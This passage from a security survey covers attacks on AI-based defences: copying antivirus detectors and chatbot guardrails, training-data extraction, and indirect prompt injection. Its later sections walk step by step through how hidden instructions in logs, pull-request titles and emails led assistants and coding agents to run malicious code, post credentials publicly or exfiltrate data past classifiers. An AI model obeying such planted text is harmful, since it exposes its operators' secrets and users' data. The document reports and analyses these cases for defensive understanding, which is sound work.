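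In 93 per cent of the malicious files, the verdict depended on fewer than 20 bytes. The researchers then trained a separate network for each product to predict both its verdict and the short regions around those bytes. On test files, the networks matched the products' verdicts 97.43 per cent of the time. Two methods from Rigaki and Garcia's study, trained on the same files, reached about 94.6 per cent.

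The predicted regions covered 85.07 per cent of the decisive bytes that the researchers had found, while taking up only 0.05 per cent of the files' contents. On average, 36 per cent of the predicted regions contained no known decisive bytes, and for Windows Defender the figure was 64 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that some of these regions may be real patterns that their scans had missed.

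A change to a file could also make a detection disappear by accident, for example by damaging the file's structure. The researchers could check for this with ClamAV because its detection signatures are public. They looked up the signatures each malicious file had triggered and tried to find the matching parts of the file. They succeeded for 96.64 per cent of the files, and in 97.39 per cent of those, the bytes AVHunter had found overlapped with the matching part.

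This is good evidence that the scans found the content ClamAV detects. But the check did not test the trained network's predictions, and it counted any overlap, however small, as a success. The researchers could not do the same check on the ten commercial products, whose signatures are secret.

A verdict that depends on a dozen bytes looks more like a match with a fixed pattern than the output of a trained model, which would usually depend on evidence from the whole file. AVHunter may therefore have copied fixed patterns rather than a trained model. Yang and colleagues make a similar point, citing earlier work which found that most detection in commercial antivirus still comes from static checks, which test a file's contents without running it. Their method also favours this kind of verdict, because they used the products' static scans and set a limit of 20 decisive bytes per file.

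Part of what AVHunter copied may therefore be patterns rather than machine learning. That could be worse for the vendor, because the patterns are the detection rules themselves.

### Guardrails

Some chatbot operators use guardrails that anyone can download. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that identifies which of four open-source guardrails a chatbot is using, with perfect accuracy in several settings. An attacker who knows which guardrail is in use can download it instead of building a copy.

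In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) tried to copy the private guardrails of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 using only the chatbots' answers. They trained a small open language model (8 billion parameters) to respond as each chatbot did. Copying one chatbot's guardrails cost less than 85 dollars in fees, and the copies reached a "rule matching rate" above 0.92.

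The researchers measured that rate with a multiple-choice quiz on values, covering nine areas of philosophy and ethics. It does not measure the share of requests that the copy and the original both block. Two language models could also give similar answers to such a quiz without either being a copy of the other.

The results were weaker on harmful requests. Yao and colleagues used a separate model to rate how toxic the answers were, with lower scores meaning safer answers. On one set of requests designed to get around safety rules, ChatGPT scored 0.025 and its copy scored 0.201, which was much worse than ChatGPT but better than the 0.254 of the best copy made with older methods. The gap was smaller on a second set of requests, where ChatGPT scored 0.164 and the copy 0.219. When GPT-4o rated the answers to that second set, the copies of all three chatbots scored as slightly safer than the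 originals, so the result depends partly on which model does the rating.

It is also hard to tell what the copies reproduce. A chatbot may refuse a request because a separate filter blocked it or because its developer trained the model to refuse. The two kinds of refusal look the same from outside, and Yao and colleagues' definition of a guardrail includes both. Their copies are best described as reproducing the chatbot's overall behaviour when it receives a harmful request.

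### From a copy to an attack

Copying a detector is often treated as a danger to everyone the detector protects. The argument goes like this:

1. The copy gives the same answers as the original.
2. Whatever deceives the copy also deceives the original.
3. The original does not change before the attacker strikes.

If all three hold, an attacker can prepare in private and expect to succeed on the first real attempt.

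Agreement above 97 per cent seems to settle the first premise, but an intruder mainly needs the copy to make the same mistakes as the original. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often it does. When two detectors that return only labels disagree about a file, exactly one of them is right. It follows that

shared mistakes = (100 + agreement − accuracy of the original − accuracy of the copy) / 2

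with everything in per cent. For the first antivirus product in Rigaki and Garcia's study, this gives (100 + 97.37 − 98.20 − 99.11) / 2 = 0.03. The product was wrong about 1.80 per cent of the files, so the copy repeated about one in sixty of its mistakes.

| Original | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copy | Agreement | Share of the original's mistakes that the copy repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
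| First product, Rigaki and Garcia | 98.20% | 99.11% | 97.37% | about 2% |
| Fourth product, Rigaki and Garcia | 96.91% | 97.98% | 96.93% | about 33% |
| Average of 11 products, AVHunter | 91.46% | 91.04% | 97.43% | about 87% |
| FProtect, AVHunter | 66.22% | 65.73% | 97.88% | about 98% |

The first two estimates are uncertain, because the products made so few mistakes that a small error in the published percentages would change the estimates a lot. But the contrast with AVHunter is large. The copy of the first product agreed with the correct answers more often than with the product, so it would be nearly useless for finding out what the product misses. FProtect was wrong about a third of the files, and its copy was wrong about almost exactly the same ones, which would be very unlikely for an independent detector.

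AVHunter's method is only part of the explanation. Yang and colleagues also retrained one of Rigaki and Garcia's methods on their own files, and the same formula gives about 87 per cent for that too. The number of answers and the choice of files probably matter more. Yang and colleagues trained on about 200,000 files, many of which the products got wrong, so there were far more mistakes to learn from.

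The second premise can fail even when the copy is good. The copy may classify files by their general resemblance to malware, while the product looks for a particular pattern. A change that makes a file look more ordinary could then get past the copy but leave the pattern in place, so the product would still detect it. Yang and colleagues think this is why earlier copies were of limited use against real products.

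Attacks prepared with copies have had mixed results. In Rigaki and Garcia's tests, malware prepared with a copy got past the products less often than malware prepared against the products themselves, and two of the four products caught nearly as much of the copy-prepared malware as of the unaltered malware. In the AVHunter tests, malware prepared with the copies got past the originals' static scans 83.78 per cent of the time on average. The copies also helped the researchers make nine of the eleven products flag harmless programs, which may lead customers to switch off their scanners.

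Another of Rigaki and Garcia's comparisons counts against the argument. They prepared malware using the three public classifiers, which had learned nothing from the antivirus products, and it did about as well against the products as malware prepared with the copies. In that experiment, copying the product gave the attacker little advantage over using a free download. Rigaki and Garcia still think copies are the better choice, because an attacker can keep them up to date, while a public model gets older. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

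For guardrails, Yao and colleagues' results suggest that the second premise is weak. A copy that is more permissive than the original lets through requests that the original blocks, so getting a request past the copy is weak evidence that it will get past ChatGPT.

Yang and colleagues retested their copies of seven products after three and seven months, while the vendors continued to update the products. They left out the other four products because these were offline tools or had been discontinued. Average agreement between the copies and the products fell from 97.53 per cent to 96.39 per cent after three months and 95.94 per cent after seven. However, the researchers used the same test files each time, and a vendor has little reason to change its verdict on a file it has already classified correctly. High agreement on old files is therefore expected, and doesn't show that a seven-month-old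 copy would agree with the product about new malware.

The altered malware is a better test. Its success rate fell by 7.26 percentage points on average over the seven months, and by 16.08 points against Windows Defender. Most of it still evaded detection, at least by static scans.

Connecting a product to the internet can make a much bigger difference. One of Rigaki and Garcia's four products detected 47 to 49 per cent of one set of altered malware offline and 82 to 83 per cent online. Another barely improved. Going online gave the products both newer updates and access to the vendors' cloud services, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Either way, a copy of an offline scanner doesn't reproduce everything that protects a customer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that files passing a static scan may still be caught when they run or when a cloud service analyses them.

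The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that the attacker needs a copy. Anyone can buy an antivirus product and test malware on it directly. Rigaki and Garcia found this more effective than using a copy but very slow, and they stopped one run after 24 hours. Online products also soon began detecting much of the altered malware. The main benefits of a copy are therefore speed and privacy, which would matter more to someone testing thousands of files against several products than to someone who needs to get a single file through once.

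The argument is strongest for static antivirus scanning, where a patient attacker can make a copy that misses most of the malware that the product misses. It is weaker for a full antivirus product with cloud analysis and frequent updates, and weakest for chatbot guardrails.

### Should a defence depend on secrecy?

If copying is this feasible, vendors might be wrong to rely on secrecy. In the nineteenth century, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security engineers have since applied his principle widely, and they use "security by obscurity" as a criticism.

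*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) distinguishes between relying mainly on secrecy and using it as one protection among many. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should avoid relying mainly on secrecy, but they don't have to publish every detail of a system.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences for machine learning, gives two conditions for relying on a secret. The secret must be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it through queries. A password can meet both conditions. A detector's weights meet neither very well, because retraining takes time and money, and queries can reveal much of what the detector has learned. A list of signatures is easier to replace because entries can be changed one at a time, but the AVHunter results suggest that queries can reveal it too.

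*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) adds that keeping a model's design secret gains little, because an employee can also leak the model, or someone with a device that runs it can reverse-engineer the software.

However, the comparison with cryptography is limited. A good cipher remains secure after publication because breaking it without the key would take an impossible amount of computation, but nobody has a comparable guarantee for a spam filter. If a company announces that its filter treats domains less than thirty days old as suspicious, a spammer can register a domain and wait a month. Most detectors depend to some extent on attackers not knowing, or not bothering to find out, what the detectors check.

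Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, questions the principle itself. Modern cryptography assumes that attackers have limited computing power but will find any method of attack that exists. Real attackers also have limited ingenuity and have to learn about a system by trial and error. Pavlovic asks whether a system could gain some security by studying the attacker in return and adapting. On this view, even temporary secrecy can be useful if the defender learns faster than the attacker.

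*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) proposes that the defender leave some informative features out of the working detector and keep them for a second, hidden one. Suppose an email filter checks only the wording of messages, while a hidden detector checks the links. A spammer who has studied the filter will fix the wording and ignore the links. A message with perfect wording and suspicious links is then a likely attempt to deceive the filter. The paper argues that this is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle, because the defence doesn't rely on secrecy alone.

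This kind of secret meets the two conditions better. Queries can't reveal features that never affect the visible answer, and the defender can choose different features if the first ones leak. But the working detector has less information, so it will probably make more mistakes. The secret also lasts only while the defender avoids visible reactions. If the defender blocks the spammer's account whenever the links look wrong, the spammer can learn about the links from the blocking.

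The AVHunter results cover ClamAV, which publishes its signatures, and ten commercial products, which do not. Malware prepared with a copy got past ClamAV 75 per cent of the time, the lowest rate of all eleven products. This suggests that secrecy gave the commercial vendors little protection against someone willing to run several million scans. With only one open product in the test, the results can't show that openness helps, and an attacker could read ClamAV's signatures without making a copy.

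A vendor can measure how much its product depends on secrecy. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends testing a defence against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. A vendor could give one group of testers the weights and rules, give another group only the product, and compare how much malware each gets through. The difference is the protection that secrecy adds, which customers would lose if someone made a perfect copy.

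## Recovering the data a security model was trained on

A vendor can retrain a detector after someone copies it, but can't undo the leak of a customer's confidential email. Besides customers' emails and submitted files, the training data may include network traffic records and, for an assistant, the notes analysts write during incidents.

How much a model reveals about these records depends on the attack. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as a contract, and finds out whether it was in the training data. Model inversion reconstructs a typical input for one of the model's classes, which may not match any real record. Training-data extraction recovers actual records, such as a paragraph from an incident note. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) also mentions attacks that reveal a fact about the training data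 as a whole. For example, a classifier trained on Bitcoin logs can reveal whether the machines that produced the logs had patches for Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws.

Even training data that looks dull can be sensitive. Computers in a botnet (a network of infected machines) often look for their controller by trying thousands of generated domain names, most of which don't exist. Some detectors learn to tell these failed lookups from ordinary ones. Drichel, Holmes and colleagues (2021) point out in *The More, the Better?* that the ordinary failed lookups include employees' typing errors, which hint at the websites they visit, and requests from outdated software, which an intruder could attack.

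### Membership inference

Training reduces a model's loss, a measure of its error on each record. If a model gives the correct label probability p, the usual loss is −ln p. A malicious email that the model rates 0.99 likely to be malicious has a loss of 0.01, and one it rates 0.60 has a loss of 0.51. Models often fit their training records better than new ones, so a low loss suggests that a record was in the training data.

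Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, developed an attack that infers whether a given record was in a model's training data. They trained "shadow models" to imitate the target. Because they knew which records each shadow model had been trained on, they could train another model to recognise how its answers differed between those records and others. The attack's median accuracy was 94 per cent against models built by Google's service and 74 per cent against those built by Amazon's, each trained on 10,000 shopping records. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

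An attack can have better than even average accuracy and still be useless. Carlini and colleagues tested a simple method that uses only the loss to guess whether an image was in a classifier's training data, and it was right about 60 per cent of the time. But among the 1 per cent of images with the lowest losses, where the method should be most reliable, only 48 per cent were in the training data. An easy image has a low loss whether or not the classifier was trained on it.

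Their own attack therefore asks how the model should behave on this particular record:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without it.
2. For each one, the attacker notes the probability p of the correct label and converts it to φ = ln(p / (1 − p)), because these values roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve.
3. The attacker fits one normal curve to the models with the record and another to the models without it.
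4. The attacker queries the target and compares the height of the two curves at the observed value:

Λ = density of φ if the record was in the data / density of φ if it was not

This is a likelihood-ratio test. Suppose the target gives a malicious email a score of 0.97, so φ is about 3.48. Shadow models trained on the email average 4.0 and those trained without it average 1.0, both with a standard deviation of 1. Λ is then about 19, which is strong evidence that the email was in the training data. For a blatant phishing message with the same score but averages of 4.0 and 3.8, Λ is about 0.92, which is almost no evidence either way.

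Carlini and colleagues set the threshold so that the test wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of examples that were not in the training data. It correctly identified 8.4 per cent of training examples for an image classifier with ten categories, 27.6 per cent for one with a hundred, and 1.4 per cent for a small language model. Shokri and colleagues' method identified 0.3 and 1.6 per cent for the two image classifiers.

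The newer attack used 256 shadow models. At six minutes each for the image classifiers, training them takes about a day of computing, but imitating a detector that learned from millions of files would take far more. The attack also needs the model's scores, and Carlini and colleagues left open whether attacks that use only labels can work at such a low false positive rate. A typical antivirus product, which returns only a label, may therefore be a harder target. Comparable tests on malware detectors and email filters are hard to find.

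### How often "member" is right

Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 files, of which 100 were in the training data. A test that detects 10 per cent of the training files at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent correctly flags 10 files and wrongly flags about 100 of the other 99,900. About 1 in 11 of the flagged files was in the training data.

Rezaei and Liu argued in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) that such false alarms make the attacks impractical, since most candidates in the real world are non-members. Carlini and colleagues' attack weakens this objection because it still catches some members at a much stricter threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.001 per cent, it caught 2.2 per cent of members for the ten-category classifier and 11.2 per cent for the other. With the same 100,000 files, a verdict of "member" would be right about 69 per cent of the time for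 the first classifier and 92 per cent for the second, but only 8 per cent for the language model.

The attacker's prior suspicions matter just as much. A company might have good reason to think a supplier uploaded its contract to a scanning service. If the chance was 50 per cent beforehand, a "member" answer from the original test raises it to 99 per cent, although the test misses nine in ten real members. A malware author might want to know whether a vendor has a sample of an unreleased tool, but it would usually be easier to scan the tool and see whether the vendor's product detects it.

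*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) concludes that membership inference attacks are a weak threat under realistic conditions. That seems right for searching through many files, but less clearly right for testing a single file that someone has reason to suspect was in the training data.

### Rebuilding typical inputs

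*Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020), a survey, reproduces the best-known example of model inversion, an image of a face that researchers recovered using only the person's name and the confidence scores of a facial recognition system. Each class in such a system is one person, so a typical member of the class looks like that person. A malware detector may have only two classes, and a typical malicious file is not confidential. A product that learns each employee's login habits to spot stolen accounts would be closer to the face example.

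Shokri and colleagues object more generally that inversion doesn't produce an actual training record, and that what it reveals may be true of the whole population, including people whose data the developer never had. Drichel and colleagues add that inversion performs poorly against complex models, and they consider it a minor threat to botnet detectors.

Someone might also be able to recover data from the features a detector uses. *Sharing FANCI Features* (Holmes, Drichel and Meyer, 2021) studied a botnet detector that turns each domain name into 45 numbers, such as its length and its share of vowels. These numbers don't encode which letters occur where, so "mailhost" and "nailhost" would get almost identical numbers. The researchers trained a neural network on real failed lookups to turn the numbers back into names, and it did badly. They concluded that organisations could share the features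 with little risk.

That conclusion is weaker for names an attacker can guess. The program that computes the features is public, so an attacker could run it on a list of likely names and look for a match. A match wouldn't be proof, but few real names would share all 45 numbers.

### Detectors that several organisations train together

In federated learning, several organisations train one model without pooling their data. A server sends each participant the current model. The participant trains it briefly on its own records and returns an update, a list of changes to the weights. The server averages the updates and starts another round.

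Sites train a detector jointly because each can then learn from attacks it has rarely or never seen. In *PVBRF-ID*, Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) simulated ten oilfield sites with a public dataset of industrial network traffic. Detectors trained on a single site's data averaged 0.54 on macro-F1, a measure that gives rare and common attack types equal weight. Joint training raised the score to 0.71.

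But a training record can be calculated from an update. A neuron in the first layer multiplies the record x by its weights and adds a number called the bias. If the participant trains on one record, the gradient (the direction and size of the change) is g for the bias and g × x for the weights. Dividing the we
gradient by the bias gradient gives x. For example, if the record is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and g is 0.5, the server receives 0.5 and (0.10, 0.35, 0.05), and dividing the second by the first recovers the record exactly.

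Adding a second record, (0.6, 0.1, 0.9) with a g of 0.3, stops this from working. The server now receives only the totals, 0.8 and (0.28, 0.38, 0.32), and dividing the second by the first gives (0.35, 0.475, 0.40), which matches neither record. The attacker can instead use gradient inversion, which means guessing a record, calculating the update it would cause and adjusting the guess until that update matches the one the server received.

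Chen, Zhao and colleagues tried both methods on intrusion detectors in *FedDef* (2022). In one example from KDD99, an old public dataset of network connections, gradient inversion recovered the connection's exact duration, protocol and service, and the approximate number of bytes sent. They also used recovered traffic to generate malicious traffic that sometimes evaded another detector, Kitsune, even when participants had used existing defences.

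Their own defence has each participant replace its records with artificial ones that look very different but produce nearly the same update. With the best settings, it reduced accuracy by at most 3 per cent, and traffic generated from the recovered records never evaded Kitsune. These results come from its designers' tests, so an attacker who adapts to the defence might do better.

The attacker in that study knew the model's design, the range of each feature and the number of records behind each update. Huang, Gupta and colleagues found in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) that some attacks became much weaker without such strong assumptions. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) cites work showing that the search can get stuck or take too many steps for some production systems. But attacks are becoming less limited. *A Unified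 Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes attacks that handle large batches, combine several rounds of updates or recover text from language models.

An update can reveal sensitive information even if nobody can rebuild a single record from it. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, each update combined 30 training steps of 128 records, which would make individual records much harder to recover. But the server could still estimate each site's mix of traffic, including the attacks it was suffering, from changes to the biases in the model's last layer. If a model predicts that 5 per cent of traffic is password attacks and a site's true share is 30 per cent, training raises the bias for that class. The estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true mix.

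Secret sharing can hide the updates. Each site splits every number into two parts, one of them chosen at random, so 7 might become 52 and −45. It sends each part to a different server. The servers add up the parts from all sites and combine only the totals. An attacker with one server's parts did no better than chance, but the attack worked as well as before with both servers' parts, so the protection depends on the servers not colluding. The system also sent about 19 times as much data as ordinary federated learning, and the researchers simulated some of the cryptography rather than building it.

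Hiding updates from the server also makes it hard to spot a participant who is poisoning the model. Aljumaily and colleagues added checks that work on the hidden updates. These checks limited crude sabotage but almost never stopped planted backdoors.

Experiments on security models are hard to find, and both of these used public datasets rather than an operator's own traffic. They still show that keeping records on an operator's own systems is not enough to keep them private.

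An organisation that only wants to protect its own network may not need to take part in federated learning. Drichel and colleagues trained botnet detectors on failed domain lookups from two universities, an association of universities and Siemens. In one set-up, a detector trained on a single network wrongly flagged 0.32 per cent of harmless domain names on that network. When all four organisations trained it together, the rate rose to 0.58 per cent. Joint training did help on networks that had not taken part in it, where training by three organisations lowered the rate from 2.17 to 1.40 per cent.

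### Text that a language model has memorised

A language model can reproduce passages from its training data, unlike an email filter, which outputs a score. Reproducing training data is a separate problem from leaking files the model can read while it works. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, in which a researcher gives the model 50 tokens from a training document and checks whether the next 50 tokens it produces match the original.

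In an early demonstration published in 2021, Nicholas Carlini and others generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and used membership inference to pick out passages the model had probably memorised. Some contained real people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Wang and Luan cite this work as evidence that extraction can be reduced to membership inference, so a better membership test also improves extraction.

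More recent models can reproduce much longer passages. In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and others found that Llama 3.1 70B, a model that anyone can download, had memorised some books heavily. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested commercial models, mostly on those books, and extracted long, nearly exact passages. In a few cases it recovered whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. This shows that restricting users to queries doesn't prevent extraction. The result is weaker evidence that customer records can be extracted, because the researchers chose books they expected the models to have memorised, and a famous book probably appears in the training data many times.

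A security vendor is more likely to fine-tune an existing model, training it further on a smaller collection of the vendor's own data, than to train one from scratch. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tested fine-tuned models that can fill gaps anywhere in a text. One model reproduced 0.41 per cent of training snippets exactly when the attacker supplied the beginning and end, and 0.18 per cent with only the beginning. At the higher rate, an attacker could recover about 400 exact passages from 100,000 incident notes, but only if they already had part of every note.

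When the attacker instead showed the model tokens scattered through each snippet, it filled in 56 per cent of the missing ones but got only 0.37 per cent of snippets completely right. Most of the correct tokens were easy to guess from their neighbours. In an incident note, phrases like "the user reported" would be easy to guess, while a password or a server's name would be hard. The share of recovered tokens could therefore make the leak look much worse than it is.

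### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the trained model. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one person's data. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

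With a small ε, the procedure is almost equally likely to produce a given model with or without that person's data. The term δ is a very small allowance for exceptions.

DP-SGD is the standard method for training a model with differential privacy. At each training step, the software calculates how each record would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, adds the changes together and then adds random noise. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that Google and Meta have used DP-SGD. Google has also released VaultGemma, a language model trained with differential privacy.

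The definition limits the share of members that any membership inference test can catch to at most e^ε times the test's false positive rate, plus δ. The table shows this limit, ignoring δ, beside the accuracy of a network described in *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024).

| ε | Most members a test can catch at a 0.1% false positive rate | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | No limit | 86% |
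| 8 | No useful limit | 73% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 67% |

At an ε of 8, the network loses 13 points of accuracy, and the privacy guarantee rules out almost nothing. The survey reports that such large values still hinder real attacks, though there is no longer a mathematical guarantee that they will. *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022) calls the loss of accuracy at an ε of 1 or less unacceptable. In its experiments, ordinary measures against overfitting protected the data about as well as differential privacy and took much less training time.

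Privacy protection reduces some models' performance more than others'. *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* (Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis, 2026) reports losses of up to 35 per cent for a larger network and under 18 per cent for a smaller one on the same sensor data. The macro-F1 of Aljumaily and colleagues' intrusion detector fell from 0.708 to 0.615 at an ε of 17, which they considered too large to be a meaningful guarantee.

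Their setting was demanding because they were trying to hide a whole site's contribution rather than one record. Vendors also have to choose between protecting each record and protecting everything a customer contributed. A guarantee with an ε of 1 for each email weakens to roughly 10 for a customer who contributed ten emails, so a vendor that quotes an ε should also say which of the two it applies to.

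Differential privacy may reduce the accuracy of security models more than most, because it limits what a model can learn from a handful of samples, and a detector sometimes has to learn a new malware family from that few. Carlini and colleagues cite research suggesting that the most accurate models may need to memorise some of their training data.

### Removing duplicates and leaving records out

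A vendor can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data, because language models are more likely to memorise repeated text. In 2022, Katherine Lee and others reported that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages about ten times less often. Security data is full of repetition, since one phishing campaign can send the same message to thousands of people. Exact matching misses copies that differ only in the recipient's name, so the vendor also has to look for near-duplicates. A model can still memorise a passage that appears only once.

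The surest protection is to keep customer records out of training. For botnet detection, malicious domain names are available from public collections and don't need to be kept private. The harmless names are sensitive, but Drichel and colleagues found that public lists of harmless domains were not good enough for training a detector to work on a private network's failed lookups. A vendor could leave each customer's harmless traffic on that customer's own systems and train a separate detector there. This arrangement also gave fewer false alarms than federated learning on an organisation's own network.

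For an assistant, a vendor can leave incident notes out of training and let the model look them up when an analyst needs them. This keeps the notes out of the weights and lets the vendor delete one without retraining the model, but the assistant's access to the notes then needs protection.

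## Getting data out through an AI security assistant

An assistant that looks up incident notes can leak them even if they were never in its training data. An outsider without an account or password can cause such a leak through indirect prompt injection, by getting instructions into text that the assistant will read.

### One leak from start to finish

Suppose a retailer's security team has an assistant that summarises alerts. It can search the company's logs and incident notes, and its answers appear in a browser window.

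1. An outsider sends a request to the retailer's public website. Each request has a field in which the browser identifies itself, and the sender can write anything there. The outsider writes instructions for an AI assistant, and the server stores them in its log.
2. The next morning, an analyst asks for a summary of the night's alerts. The software adds the log entry to the model's input, and the model follows the instructions.
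3. The assistant searches the incident notes and finds a list of laptops that still lack a security update.
4. The model's answer includes an image with an address on the outsider's server, and the list is part of that address. When the analyst's browser tries to load the image, it sends the list to the outsider.

The analyst sees an ordinary summary with a broken image. The leak needed four conditions, and it fails if any one of them is missing:

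| Condition | What happens without it | What the outsider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the outsider's text | The model never receives the instructions | Nothing through the assistant |
| The model follows the text | The summary reports a strange log entry | Try again with different wording |
| The assistant can reach private data | There is nothing worth sending | Mislead the analyst |
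| The assistant has a way to send data out | The list stays inside the company | Mislead the analyst, or misuse the assistant's other functions |

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally all at once. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", assumes that the model will sometimes follow hostile text. An operator can control what an assistant reads, what it can open and where it can send data, but nobody can determine in advance how a model will respond to every possible wording.

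### Why security tools are exposed

Security assistants read hostile text all day, unlike most office assistants, which see it only occasionally. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that attackers write much of what a security log contains, including the web addresses they request and the usernames they try. A single request can carry both an attack and instructions to describe that attack as harmless. The attacker needs no separate way to deliver those instructions, because the defender's own systems record the request and pass it to the assistant.

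The operator of an office assistant could stop it from reading email from outside the company, but a phishing filter has to read that email to do its job. The filter's operator would instead have to remove its access to private data or its means of sending data out, and security tools tend to have plenty of both. An investigation may lead to any mailbox or laptop, so a security assistant often has permission to search them all.

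Instructions hidden in software can also turn a security review into an attack on the reviewer. The AI Now Institute's 2026 *Exploit Brief* describes a test in which researchers added misleading files to a copy of an open-source library, then asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to test its security. Both agents ran a malicious program from the library, which gave the attacker control of the machine. When the researchers asked two of the underlying models directly whether the code contained injection attempts, neither found any.

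The agents were in modes that let them run commands without human approval if another model classified the commands as safe. The researchers report repeated successes but no success rate, and they stopped once the program had run. An attacker with that much control could then read any files and keys the agent's account can open.

### The code reviewer that published its keys

Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Review* works on GitHub, a site where developers store and share software. When someone proposes a change, known as a pull request, the tool has a Claude model check it for security flaws and posts a comment on any it finds. The security engineer Aonan Guan found that a pull request's title could make the tool publish the project's credentials. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's April 2026 disclosure.

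Whoever opens a pull request chooses its title, and the software copied the title into the model's input unchanged. The model could run commands on the machine that hosted the review, with access to the key for the project's Claude account and a token for its GitHub repository. In Guan's demonstration, the model returned these credentials as a security "finding", and the tool posted them in a comment that the attacker could read. The credentials also appeared in a log that few people check.

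By default, GitHub withholds secrets when a pull request comes from a fork, an outsider's own copy of the project. An outsider could therefore attack only projects whose maintainers override that protection, which Guan says some do.

Guan reported the flaw in October 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10 and paid a $100 reward. It blocked one command Guan had used and added security advice to the documentation. It also said it had not designed the tool to withstand prompt injection.

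Guan replied that another common command would reveal the same information. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Guan did not attempt a full attack on the repaired version. Anthropic tells users to run the tool only on trusted pull requests and recommends that a maintainer approve each run for outside contributors. With that restriction, the tool can still catch honest mistakes, but it isn't suitable for checking the changes most likely to be hostile.

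Guan then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test two other agents. They got Google's Gemini CLI Action, which responds to questions and reports posted on GitHub, to post its own key in a public comment. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the system prompt, but left the agent's tools unchanged.

GitHub's Copilot Agent, which writes code, had three extra protections:

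- A filter removed credentials from the part of the system that runs commands, but other programs on the same machine still had them, and a command could read them there.
- A scanner checked outgoing code for credentials, but it looked for their usual form, and a simple encoding disguised them.
- A firewall restricted outgoing connections, but it had to allow GitHub, where the agent submits its work. The credentials left in an ordinary code submission.

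This attack also needed a person to assign the agent a task, though the person could not see the instructions hidden in it. GitHub paid 500 dollars and called the problem a known architectural limitation. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that GitHub's plans from March 2026 include a firewall for outgoing traffic and tighter limits on which tasks can use a secret.

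The Next Web found that none of the three companies issued a public advisory or an entry in the CVE catalogue. Security scanners rely on such entries, so they would not flag a project still using an old version. The Next Web also reports that attackers are already exploiting flaws of this kind, but gives no example of credentials stolen from a GitHub project. The thefts that Guan, Liu and Zhong reported were their own demonstrations.

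Microsoft threat researchers found a similar gap in Claude Code GitHub Action, a more general Anthropic tool. Anthropic had isolated the function that runs commands so it could not read the keys, but the function that reads files ran outside that isolation. Microsoft demonstrated the leak in a laboratory and reported it on April 29, 2026. Anthropic blocked access to the relevant files six days later.

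### EchoLeak and the classifier that missed it

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that answers questions using a worker's emails and files. Microsoft had given it a classifier to catch prompt injections, but Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* describes an attack that got past this classifier with a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the steps of the attack in *EchoLeak*.

The worker did not have to open the email or click on anything. When the worker later asked Copilot a question, its search could retrieve the email along with internal files. Three protections then failed in turn:

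- The classifier was meant to recognise instructions aimed at an AI. The email looked like a normal business request to its human recipient, so the classifier let it through.
- A second filter removed web links from Copilot's answers, but it missed links in one of the standard formats.
- The worker's browser refused to load images from unapproved sites. One approved site was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other web addresses on request, so the data could leave through Microsoft's own system.

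The attack could expose anything in the model's input, including the conversation so far and any files Copilot had retrieved. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, a month before the public disclosure. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Microsoft said that Aim Labs' report let it act before the flaw affected customers. Microsoft runs the service, so it is best placed to know, but outsiders can't check its records. A victim would have had trouble noticing a real attack, because the answer did not mention the email and the data left through an approved service.

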